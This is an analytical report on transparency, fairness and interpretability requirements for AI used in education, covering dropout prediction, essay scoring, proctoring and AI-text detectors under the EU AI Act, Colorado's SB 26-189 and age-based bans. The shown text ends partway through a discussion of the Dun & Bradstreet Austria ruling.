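# Requirements for transparent, accountable and fair AI in education, and the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

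## Educational AI systems and the terms used to regulate them

Schools, universities and examination bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which students will leave before they graduate, to score essays, to sort applicants, to monitor examinations and to tutor. Each system uses a model, a procedure that turns data about a student, or their work, into a prediction, a score or a text. Developers usually fit the model to past records, so it reproduces patterns in what happened to earlier students or in how people marked earlier essays. Laws, guidelines and purchasing contracts call for these systems to be transparent, accountable and fair, and often for people to be able to understand how they reach a result. A model simple enough for a teacher to follow may predict less well than a complicated one, which is the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

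Duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider is the company or body that develops and supplies a system. A deployer is the school, university, district or examination body that uses it on students. Their duties depend a good deal on how the system is used. Summative assessment counts towards a grade or qualification, while formative assessment only guides further learning, and the same essay scorer can be used for both. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by intended use, and several educational uses are included.

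### What goes in, what comes out and who acts

Early-warning systems score students by their predicted risk of failing or leaving before they graduate. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, including test results, family income, race and school size. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with each name marked green, yellow or red, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). High-school counsellors used the scores to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for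 acting on a score and kept no systematic record of how they responded.

Automated essay scorers mark written answers. Texas has used one on its state tests since December 2023, and the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how it works. The engine learns from answers that people have already scored. It gives each new answer a score and a confidence value, which estimates how likely a human scorer is to agree. At least a quarter of answers then go to human scorers, as do answers that the engine flags as unusual or low in confidence. If a person scores an answer, that score stands. Districts can also request a human rescore. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 64,489 such requests for the spring 2026 reading tests.

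Admission tools read applications and return a ranking or recommendation to admissions staff. Placement tools use test results and coursework to suggest a course or level. Universities like the speed, and some hope to avoid human prejudice, but *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) warns that a system can repeat existing biases at scale if its data or algorithms contain them. Examination monitoring tools take in webcam video and other signals from a student's computer and flag behaviour they treat as suspicious. An invigilator or teacher has to decide what a flag means. This judgement matters because the tools may flag innocent behaviour and so lead to unfair allegations of cheating, as *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out.

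AI-writing detectors assign a label to a text. GPTZero, one of two detectors that *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examines, labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. The teacher or admissions reader must then decide whether to accuse the writer.

With an adaptive tutor, the student takes most of the actions. The tutor keeps a learner model, a running estimate of what the student knows. Kieser and colleagues describe an inner loop that gives hints and feedback within a task and an outer loop that updates the learner model and picks the next task. Some newer designs also track the student's gaze or facial expression for signs of distraction or confusion.

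Unlike the other systems, general language models were not built for any one of these jobs. A teacher can paste an essay and a marking guide into a chatbot and get back a grade with comments, and a student can do the same before handing the essay in. In 2025 about 40% of the EU's 16- to 24-year-olds used generative AI for their school or university work, according to Eurostat data in the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). Presumably they often did so without any school having chosen the tool. Texas's essay engine differs from a general language model in that the state fits it to each question and checks it against human scores for that question before using it. Texas officials give a weaker distinction, that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. A language model's internal settings ordinarily stay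 fixed while it answers, too.

### From a score to a flag

Many of these systems compute a score and then flag students by comparing it with a threshold that someone has chosen. In Wisconsin, scores ran from 0 to 100. A student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students of whom 60% had graduated on time, so a low score meant high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that the state set the threshold at 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error. The system rated a student as high risk if the score plus its margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus its margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. A score of 70 therefore meant high risk with a margin of 5, but moderate risk with a margin of 10.

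Schools could have chosen another threshold, but no calculation could have settled which one. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) asks whether a school should step in when the model gives a student a 51% chance of dropping out, or 90%. The answer depends on how much help the school can offer and how bad it is to miss a student who needs it.

A hypothetical district has 10,000 ninth-graders, of whom 1,500 will not graduate on time. Its model flags 1,500 students, 750 of them correctly. It therefore flags 750 students who will graduate on time, misses 750 who will not, and correctly leaves the other 7,750 unflagged.

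| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 7,750 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged students who are at risk, here 750 of 1,500, or 50%. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of at-risk students the system fails to flag, here 750 of 1,500, or 50%. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of students not at risk whom the system flags, here 750 of 8,500, or about 8.8%.

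These measures are easy to confuse because the same 750 wrongly flagged students make up half of the counsellor's list but less than a tenth of the students who were going to graduate anyway. A provider can therefore be correct in advertising a false alarm rate under 9%, and a counsellor can be correct in complaining that every second name is wrong. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The model is right about 8,500 of the 10,000 students, or 85%, but a model that flagged nobody would also score 85%. Kieser and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a system classifies 93% of 1,000 students correctly but misses 20 of the 50 who fail.

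If anything, the invented model performs better than real ones do. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, and Perdomo and colleagues found that 70% of those in the high-risk group did too, a precision of 30%.

If the district moves the threshold to flag more students, it will miss fewer but raise more false alarms. AI-text detectors have the same trade-off. On admissions essays from before the release of ChatGPT, GPTZero raised few false alarms when only a confident "AI" label counted, but the rate rose by an order of magnitude when "Mixed" labels and lower confidence also counted. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram wrongly labelled one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts as AI-generated, but passed as fully human between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts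 that an AI had rewritten, depending on the field. The figures may well differ for student essays, but readers need both error rates to judge the tool.

### Five words and their rival meanings

For most legal duties, transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, data, error rates and use, to people who can act on them. A school can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody understands. Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, as with a short points table, a small decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a regression with few terms (a weighted sum). A complex model is one whose calculation no person can follow directly, such as a large neural network, a big ensemble of trees or a large language model.

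Explainability is a broader and vaguer term. A system is explainable if people can get a usable account of its output by any means. For a complex model, this is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which may not match what the model computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output, and a fluent explanation can be unfaithful. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a design in which one model makes the decisions and a second learns to explain them by imitating human explanations, with no guarantee that its explanations describe how the first model works. Lipton adds that people also give unfaithful explanations. For example, admissions officers have attributed their choices to "leadership" or "originality" when these explanations hid racial or gender discrimination.

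Accountability means that an identified party must answer for a decision, correct it when it is wrong and bear the consequences. No feature of a model provides this, so even a district with a readable points table may have nobody responsible for removing a wrong flag. Fairness concerns whether a system treats some groups of students worse than others without good reason. There are several ways to measure it, and they can conflict.

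Authors do not keep to these meanings. Lipton treats interpretability as the broadest term and divides it into transparency and post-hoc explanations. By transparency he means an understanding of how the model works, which has little to do with publishing documents, and he describes three levels of it. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training method, for instance when there is a proof that training will converge on a single solution.

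Kieser and colleagues, specialists writing a guide for educators, tried to present the 2018 version of this same taxonomy but inverted it. Their chapter placed explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. In notes added to the preprint in 2026, they explain that Lipton's top term is interpretability, and that what the chapter calls interpretability is mainly his post-hoc explanation. They also acknowledge that a definition they had quoted for explainability was in fact one of interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and separates intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explainability.

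A contract that says only that the system "shall be interpretable" is ambiguous. A provider who offers a neural network with an explanation generated afterwards meets that clause in Lipton's broad sense and in the chapter's sense, but fails it if the district meant a model that its staff can work through by hand. The clause therefore has to state which meaning applies.

### A points table beside a neural network

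The six-line table below is an invented example of a calculation that a reader can follow in full. Its cut-offs for absence, suspension and moves come from Wisconsin's dashboard, and all the facts concern the previous school year.

| Line | Fact about the student | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 20 days absent | +3 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 20 days absent | +1 |
| 3 | Suspension or expulsion of 3 days or more | +2 |
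| 4 | More than one change of school | +2 |
| 5 | Failing grade in English or mathematics | +3 |
| 6 | State test score above the median | −2 |

| Total points | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of not graduating on time | 2% | 3% | 6% | 12% | 21% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 79% | 88% or more |

The risks come from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 4)/1.5)), where S is the total. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula of this kind for risk scores, which are models with few terms and whole-number points that can fit on an index card. Doctors have used such scores for decades, and *FasterRisk* finds good ones from data within minutes.

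A student with 14 days of absence, a four-day suspension and nothing else on the list gets one point for the absences and two for the suspension. That total of three points means a 34% risk, and the student is flagged if the threshold is three. If the parents can show that the suspension lasted only two days, the total falls to one point and the risk to 12%, and the student is no longer flagged. The parents can work this out without an expert. Because the points are small whole numbers, a school can also write the rule out in words, an advantage that *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) stresses. Among students whose test score is not above the median, the rule flags anyone who meets line 1, line 5, or at least two of lines 2, 3 and 4.

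A large neural network could take in the same six facts, or several hundred. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Thousands of units do this, and their outputs feed another layer that does the same. The network may have millions or billions of weights, and publishing them all would not help the parents learn how much the suspension contributed to the score. Someone could rerun the network without the suspension and see how the score changes. This is useful, but it is a post-hoc test on one student and does not show how a suspension would affect the next student's score.

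How easy a model is to understand depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a weighted sum with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a readable table does not show causes. Suspension adds two points because suspended students in the past graduated less often, whether or not the suspensions contributed to that.

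### Why the aims can pull apart

Disclosure concerns what the deployer publishes, accuracy how outputs compare with outcomes, interpretability the calculation, and fairness who bears the results, so a system can meet one of these aims and fail another. A system can be disclosed but inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that detectors' false alarm rates on one set of human-written academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, and a provider that published the higher figure would be open about a useless product. A system can also be accurate but hard to explain. One review summarised in Gunasekara and Saarela's *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* ranked neural networks ahead of decision trees and all other methods for predicting student performance, but these networks are opaque without post-hoc methods. Finally, a system can be easy to follow but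 unfair. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education scored the risk that a student was wrongly receiving a grant using three facts (type of education, age and distance from the parents' address), a rule simple enough to work through on paper. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, and that this went unnoticed for over ten years while the agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

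## Deciding which systems and uses the requirements cover

A rule that providers must publish their error rates doesn't help a student whose school uses a product the rule doesn't cover. Those writing requirements therefore need to decide early which products and uses to include, and lawmakers and school authorities have chosen differently. The EU lists the purposes for which a system must meet its most demanding requirements. Colorado covers technology that materially influences an important decision about a person. Norway and New York City have barred generative AI for younger pupils.

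### The EU's list of uses

Annex III of the AI Act sets out the uses that make a system high-risk. Its third point deals with education, and a system falls under it if the provider intends the system for any of these purposes:

- deciding on access or admission to an educational institution, or assigning people to institutions or courses (point 3(a));
- evaluating learning outcomes (point 3(b));
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to enter (point 3(c));
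- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests (point 3(d)).

The list applies to public and private institutions, from early childhood to adult education. Whether a product is on the list depends on the purpose the provider gives it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement does not change this purpose. A provider therefore cannot take a grading system off the list just by requiring a teacher to approve each grade.

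Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Any one of these is enough. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts applications by the school grade the applicant has applied for, which is a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks the applications, or labels some of the material in them "less useful", evaluates them and so does not qualify.

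A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Most products on the education list evaluate students in some way, so the Commission expects that they will often count as profiling and stay high-risk. Profiling does not by itself make an unlisted use high-risk. A dropout model, for example, profiles every student in the school, but it is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the four points.

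The Act bans one use of AI in educational institutions, inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. An AI tutor that infers frustration from a student's face to choose the next exercise would probably break the ban, even if the inference did not affect the student's grade.

The main argument for a list is predictability. A provider can tell before it sells a product whether the heavy duties apply, and the answer is the same in every member state. The European Commission also argues that a closed list keeps the rules proportionate, because most AI systems used in schools will not be on it. The drawback is that a closed list misses harmful uses that its drafters did not foresee or chose to leave out, until the Commission adds them through a formal procedure. South Korea's AI Basic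 Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a list. Its "high-impact" category includes the evaluation of students in early-childhood, primary and secondary education, but not in universities.

Schools in the EU will have to wait until 2 December 2027 for the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply to the uses in Annex III, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Until December 2027, a school that wants the Act's protections has to write them into its contracts.

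### How the Commission's draft reads the education list

The European Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft is still the most detailed account of what the four points mean, because it discusses dozens of products one by one.

Point 3(b), on evaluating learning outcomes, could cover nearly everything that happens in a classroom. The European Commission limits it to summative assessment because, in its view, only a grade or qualification seriously affects a student's path. An AI system that marks a quiz is high-risk if the quiz counts towards the final grade, even if the system only proposes the mark. Feedback on practice work is formative, so adaptive courses and tutoring systems are not covered. Nor are learning analytics platforms, which track students' engagement and progress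 and report to teachers. The Commission excludes such systems because they support learning and generally do not make final decisions about anyone's education. Software that students choose to use by themselves is also excluded, unless it leads to a recognised credential.

This line is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. Point 3(b) expressly includes outcomes that are "used to steer the learning process", and the Commission mentions automatic steering towards remedial or more advanced modules as one purpose of an evaluation. Steering is most of what an adaptive tutor does. One exercise at the wrong level does little harm, as the Commission would presumably argue, and the tutor can correct it the next day. But after a year of easy exercises, a student may be no readier for the advanced class than one whom a placement tool put with the beginners, and the Commission treats the placement tool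 as high-risk under point 3(c).

The draft also excludes checks on homework. Point 3(d) covers systems that both monitor students and detect misconduct "during tests", which the European Commission reads as a controlled situation such as a supervised written or oral examination. A plagiarism checker meets neither the timing nor the monitoring condition, because it compares finished work with a database after the student has written it unsupervised and handed it in.

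This is a reasonable reading of the wording, but it is a poor guide to where students need protection, because an accusation of cheating can do as much damage over a take-home essay as over an examination. Schools use AI-writing detectors mostly on take-home work, and some detectors have very high false alarm rates. A district that copied the EU list into its own requirements would leave out these detectors, which are among the least reliable products it is likely to buy.

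Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how teachers use it. One of the European Commission's examples is a personalised learning assistant that gives students feedback as they work and reports their grades, strengths and weaknesses at the end of each unit. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because teachers use the reports when they decide grades at the end of the academic period. Without that use, the same software would be an ordinary tutor and fall outside the high-risk category.

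This makes sense if the aim is to protect students from wrong grades, but it relies heavily on what the provider says the product is for. Suppose a provider sells a tutoring system for practice only, and a teacher consults its dashboard when deciding a borderline student's grade. The provider's classification has not changed, but the student's grade now depends partly on a system nobody checked for that purpose. A school can address this in advance in the purchasing contract. It can forbid the use of the system's reports in grading, and preferably have the provider remove grades from them, or it can require the provider to meet the high-risk standard from the start.

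The other example is harder to defend. A human proctor watching an online test suspects a student of cheating because the student keeps looking away from the screen, and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's data and reports unusual keystrokes or mouse movements that are "consistent with cheating". The European Commission exempts this system because, in its view, the system merely improves the result of a completed human activity.

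That is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Commission's definition of profiling includes using information about a person's behaviour to categorise them or infer something about them. Reporting that a student types the way cheaters type seems to be profiling, and if it is, no exemption is available. The example also seems to fail the conditions of the exemption for improvements. A person must have finished an activity and reached a result, and the system must not change the rights or legal position of anyone affected. A proctor with a suspicion has only started an assessment, and the report may lead to a formal investigation.

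One point in the Commission's favour is that people raise the suspicion and decide what to do about the report. Under the draft, however, human involvement alone cannot exempt a system. The objection is an inference, since the Commission does not discuss profiling in this example. The final guidelines may address it, but a school would be unwise to rely on the exemption in the meantime.

A similar doubt applies to a tool that flags sudden changes in how an instructor grades. The Commission exempts this tool, but not a recruitment tool that looks for deviations in hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The difference seems to be whether the tool evaluates the decisions or the people who make them, which may be hard to tell when all the flagged grades come from one teacher.

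### Colorado's test of influence on decisions

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), coverage depends on the decision being made and the part technology played in it. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repealed and replaced the state's 2024 law, the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, which would have regulated "high-risk" systems much as the EU does but never came into operation.

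The law regulates "automated decision-making technology" when it materially influences a "consequential decision". The term covers anything that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. A consequential decision concerns someone's access to, eligibility for or selection for something in one of seven domains, including "an education enrollment or an education opportunity". An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. The law also excludes classroom personalisation, routine academic administration and student support, unless they materially influence a consequential decision.

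This definition is based on computation, so it covers even very simple models. A points table for dropout risk would probably count if a school's software applied it to every student and staff acted on the totals in a consequential decision. It would probably not count if a counsellor calculated the totals in an ordinary spreadsheet, which the law excludes. The EU Act may be narrower, because it covers only "AI systems" and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch grant agency's three-fact rule might therefore fall outside the Act if officials wrote it by hand, even though it led to unequal treatment. Simple models should not be excluded just because they are easier to check.

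Supporters of the new law say it has the right focus. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating the outcomes it produces. A test based on outcomes does not need updating each time a provider invents a product, and it covers what the school does as well as what the provider intended. The consumer and children's groups EPIC, CFA, and Fairplay (2026) support the definitions of the technology and of material influence.

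EPIC, a privacy group, is much less happy about what legislators took out. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists losses that include the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the deployer's risk management programme and impact assessments, and reports to the state's Attorney General. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same duties burdensome in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement keeps a notice to the people affected, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct inaccurate data, and human review where commercially reasonable. It also requires developers to give deployers documentation. The law now covers a wide range of uses but imposes fairly light duties, which is close to the reverse of the EU's approach. A Colorado college may have to tell an applicant that a model helped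 to reject her, but this law does not require the college to test the model for bias first.

The law largely exempts health-care bodies covered by federal health-privacy law, and it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they follow Colorado's own rules on algorithms. Small organisations are not exempt, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that non-profits are also covered, which would include most private colleges. Schools subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, are not exempt either. However, they can meet the duties on notice, correction and review through their existing student-records procedures, provided that these include a reasonable way to ask for correction and reconsideration.

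Much depends on the word "materially", which the state has not finished defining. The Attorney General's office issued a first draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), in August 2026. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the office asked for comments on two alternative standards. Under the lower threshold, a factor is material unless its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. The office would presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker sees the output or sees only what it has let through, and the decision agrees with the output. The deployer could try to rebut this presumption.

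According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption would apply to a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list. An admissions officer who selects applicants the same way is in the same position. But according to AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, one of the two standards treats a consistently applied cutoff in grade point average as evidence against material influence. If a college rejects everyone below a 2.5 average and uses AI to rank the rest, the model had no real part in the first group's rejections.

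The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wants a higher threshold. It contrasts Colorado's threshold with California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA reasonably objects that "non-de minimis factor" is vague, and schools could spend a lot of effort documenting tools that hardly matter. But a threshold like California's would exclude most of the systems in this report, because in nearly all of them a counsellor, teacher or admissions officer formally decides. The presumption seems a better way to deal with the vagueness. Without one, someone has to prove what the decision-maker was thinking, and there may be no records, as with Wisconsin's dropout scores.

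The start date, 1 January, is more settled than the rules. A revised draft of 6 October 2026 still contains a presumption of material influence, which the US Chamber of Commerce wants narrowed. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the final rules will arrive only shortly before 1 January and that the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had barred the state from acting on violations of the old law or its replacement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling organisations to prepare for 1 January.

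### Barring a technology by age

Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) describes how New York City, the largest school district in the United States, followed with a moratorium for the 2026-27 school year. The moratorium covers around 600,000 children from pre-school to eighth grade. The district is removing all student-facing generative AI for them and banning companion chatbots. Up to 50,000 high-school students can join five pilot programmes, with no more than five classes in any school. The other high-school students get lessons in AI literacy twice a year.

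Mayor Zohran Mamdani presented the moratorium as a refusal to accept the technology industry's view that AI in early education is inevitable and necessary. His position puts the burden of proof on companies, which should not test products on young children to find out whether they help. An age bar is also much easier to apply than either of the legal tests. A head teacher needs to know only what the software is and which grade the child is in, and does not have to work out the provider's intended purpose or how far a score influenced a colleague.

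Stan observes that the EU Act regulates AI used on pupils and not AI used by them. New York's moratorium does nearly the opposite. It doesn't cover a dropout model whose scores only staff see, because that model is neither generative nor student-facing. It also doesn't seem to stop a teacher from grading a seventh-grader's essay with a chatbot. But it may remove harmless or useful products. The European Commission puts a learning companion that offers text-to-speech and adjusted materials to a student with dyslexia outside the high-risk class. If the companion used generative AI, a New York sixth-grader would apparently lose access to it, unless the city makes exceptions for disability.

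An age limit may well be a sensible precaution to protect children's learning, but it cannot replace requirements on accuracy, fairness or appeal, because the systems that most need those requirements can still be used as before.

### Six products under the EU and Colorado rules

The table classifies six products by how a school might use them. "Inferred" marks a classification that neither the legal text nor the Commission's draft states directly.

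| Product and use | EU AI Act, as the draft guidelines read it | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions tool that ranks applicants for staff | High-risk, point 3(a) | Covered, if staff use the ranking and it affects who gets in |
| Essay scorer for a test that counts towards a final grade | High-risk, point 3(b) | Inferred: covered if the score decides promotion, graduation or entry to a course; unclear if it affects only a grade |
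| Adaptive mathematics tutor, for practice only | Not high-risk | Not covered, as classroom personalisation |
| Webcam monitoring of an online examination | High-risk, point 3(d) | Inferred: covered if a flag can cost the student a place or a qualification, unless the fraud exclusion applies |
| AI-writing detector for homework | Inferred: not high-risk | Inferred: covered if the result leads to suspension or expulsion; probably not if it only lowers one mark |
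| Early-warning system whose list goes to counsellors | Inferred: not high-risk if counsellors only offer help | Inferred: not covered as routine support; covered if the list decides who gets a scarce place |

The early-warning system is the hardest to classify. The Commission does not mention dropout prediction among its education examples. A system that only tells counsellors whom to talk to looks most like the learning analytics platforms that the draft leaves out. If the school also uses the score to move students into a lower-level course or a special programme, the system is helping to assign them or to set their level of education, and points 3(a) and 3(c) become relevant. It would then be profiling students for a listed use, so it could not be exempted. The provider's sales material also matters, because a brochure that offers "placement recommendations" may be enough to bring the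 system under the requirements.

In Colorado, whether the requirements apply depends on how the district uses the list. If counsellors in the hypothetical district simply call the families of the 1,500 ninth-graders flagged by its model, this is probably routine student support. But suppose the district has 1,500 places in a free summer course, and it uses the list to decide which applicants get them. A place is plausibly an "education opportunity", although the law does not define the term. The students with an adverse outcome are then the applicants whom the model did not flag, including up to 750 who will fail to graduate on time. The district would have to send explanations to these rejected applicants rather than to the flagged students.

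The EU answer for the detector depends on an analogy with plagiarism checks that holds only for unsupervised work. A school that ran the same detector on essays typed in a supervised examination would come much closer to point 3(d), since the Commission counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour and includes checks that do not happen live. An admissions office that used the detector to screen personal statements would be evaluating applications, which point 3(a) addresses. The Colorado answer also changes with the use, and the clearest case for coverage would be refusing an applicant admission because of an "AI" label.

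Colorado's law may not cover examination monitoring. The Colorado General Assembly excluded activities that relate to technologies for "fraud prevention", including identity verification and monitoring. Legislators were probably thinking of banks, since the neighbouring exclusions deal with money laundering and sanctions. But a provider of monitoring software could argue that cheating in an examination is a kind of fraud. The law does not rule this out, so a purchasing contract should settle the question.

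The table omits general chatbots because their status under both laws depends on what the provider says about them. Under the EU Act, a chatbot is not high-risk as a grading system if its provider does not intend it for grading, even though teachers use it to grade. Colorado excludes a conversational tool if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Under either law, a provider can stay out of scope by disclaiming a use it knows is common.

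A school that writes its own requirements can close this gap, and the one around homework, because it controls how AI is used there. It could adopt the EU's four purposes, which providers will have to know anyway. It could also cover any tool that staff use to accuse a student of misconduct, and any score that decides who gets a place when places are limited. The requirements would then apply to a general chatbot once a teacher uses it to mark work that counts.

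## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

Once a system is in scope, somebody has to decide what its provider and the school must disclose about it. A single document for all readers tends to be of little use to any of them, because parents can't do much with training code and auditors need more than a plain-language paragraph about fairness. It is better to start with the readers and ask what each could do with a given fact. Voters and journalists can compare districts, a school can refuse to buy, an auditor can rerun the calculation, and a student can point out a mistake in the record.

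The EU AI Act divides its duties roughly along these lines, and a purchasing contract can copy them before they take effect.

### A register entry for the public

Outsiders first need to know that a system exists. Under Article 49 of the Act, in its 2024 text, a provider must enter a high-risk system in an EU database before selling it, and public authorities must register their use of it. State schools would generally count as public authorities, but a private university using the same product would not. The provider's entry gives the system's purpose, briefly describes its inputs and logic, and includes the instructions for use.

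British central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Their template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, starts with a plain summary, then covers the responsible team, the data, the model's performance, the risks and how staff use the output. For a dropout score, how staff use it may be the most informative part, because the same score can lead to a friendly phone call or to a lower-level course. British schools and universities have no duty to publish these records, but any school authority could use the template.

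Disclosure rules should also require error rates in the entry itself, preferably as counts. The hypothetical district described earlier would publish the four counts in its table, so a reader could calculate any error rate missing from the provider's brochure. Counts also show how many test cases a percentage is based on.

### Instructions and test results for the school

A school needs to know when not to trust an AI product. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as schools, can interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, the kind of input data it needs, and the arrangements for human oversight.

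Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and for not explicitly requiring providers to disclose how fair a system is. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because Article 13 requires providers to disclose the system's performance on specific groups of people, though only "when appropriate", which the provider will usually judge.

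A contract can delete those two words. It can name the groups that matter in the district, such as students still learning the language of instruction, and require the same four counts for each. It should also let the school test the system on past work by the school's own students, and require the provider to announce any update that could change scores. Without that notice, the school may rely on test results for a version it no longer uses.

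### Data, code and logs for an auditor

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. It describes the design choices, the training data and where they came from, the tests and their results, and the measures for human oversight. The documentation is for public authorities and the bodies that certify products. Authorities can also obtain the data sets and, when testing and documents are not enough, the source code.

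Schools still have two gaps to fill. First, these provisions don't give access to a teachers' union or to a university that hires its own auditor, so the contract has to name the auditor and grant them access. Second, the Act requires logs, the automatic records of what a system did, to be kept for at least six months. If a tool places a student in a lower class in September, the student might not challenge the placement until the following June, when the log could be gone. Requirements should tie the retention period to the last date a student can appeal.

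### Notice and reasons for the student

Before the system is used, students and parents need to know that it will be used, what it will be used on, and what consequences it could have. They need this information while they can still correct a record or ask for another arrangement. Afterwards, they need the reasons for their own result.

Article 26(11) requires deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to tell people that they are subject to a system's use if it makes or assists decisions about them. Once such a decision has been made, Article 86 entitles anyone it significantly and adversely affects to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The school must provide this explanation, and may need information from the provider to do so. Colorado's new law has the same two stages, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the second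 notice is due within 30 days of an adverse outcome.

Article 86 applies even if a teacher made the final decision, which is its main advantage over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's right to an explanation concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 covers only the uses on the high-risk list, so a student accused because a detector flagged a homework essay would probably get no explanation under it.

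### What an explanation must contain under EU law

The GDPR already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest account of what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, so its explanation did not fit the refusal.

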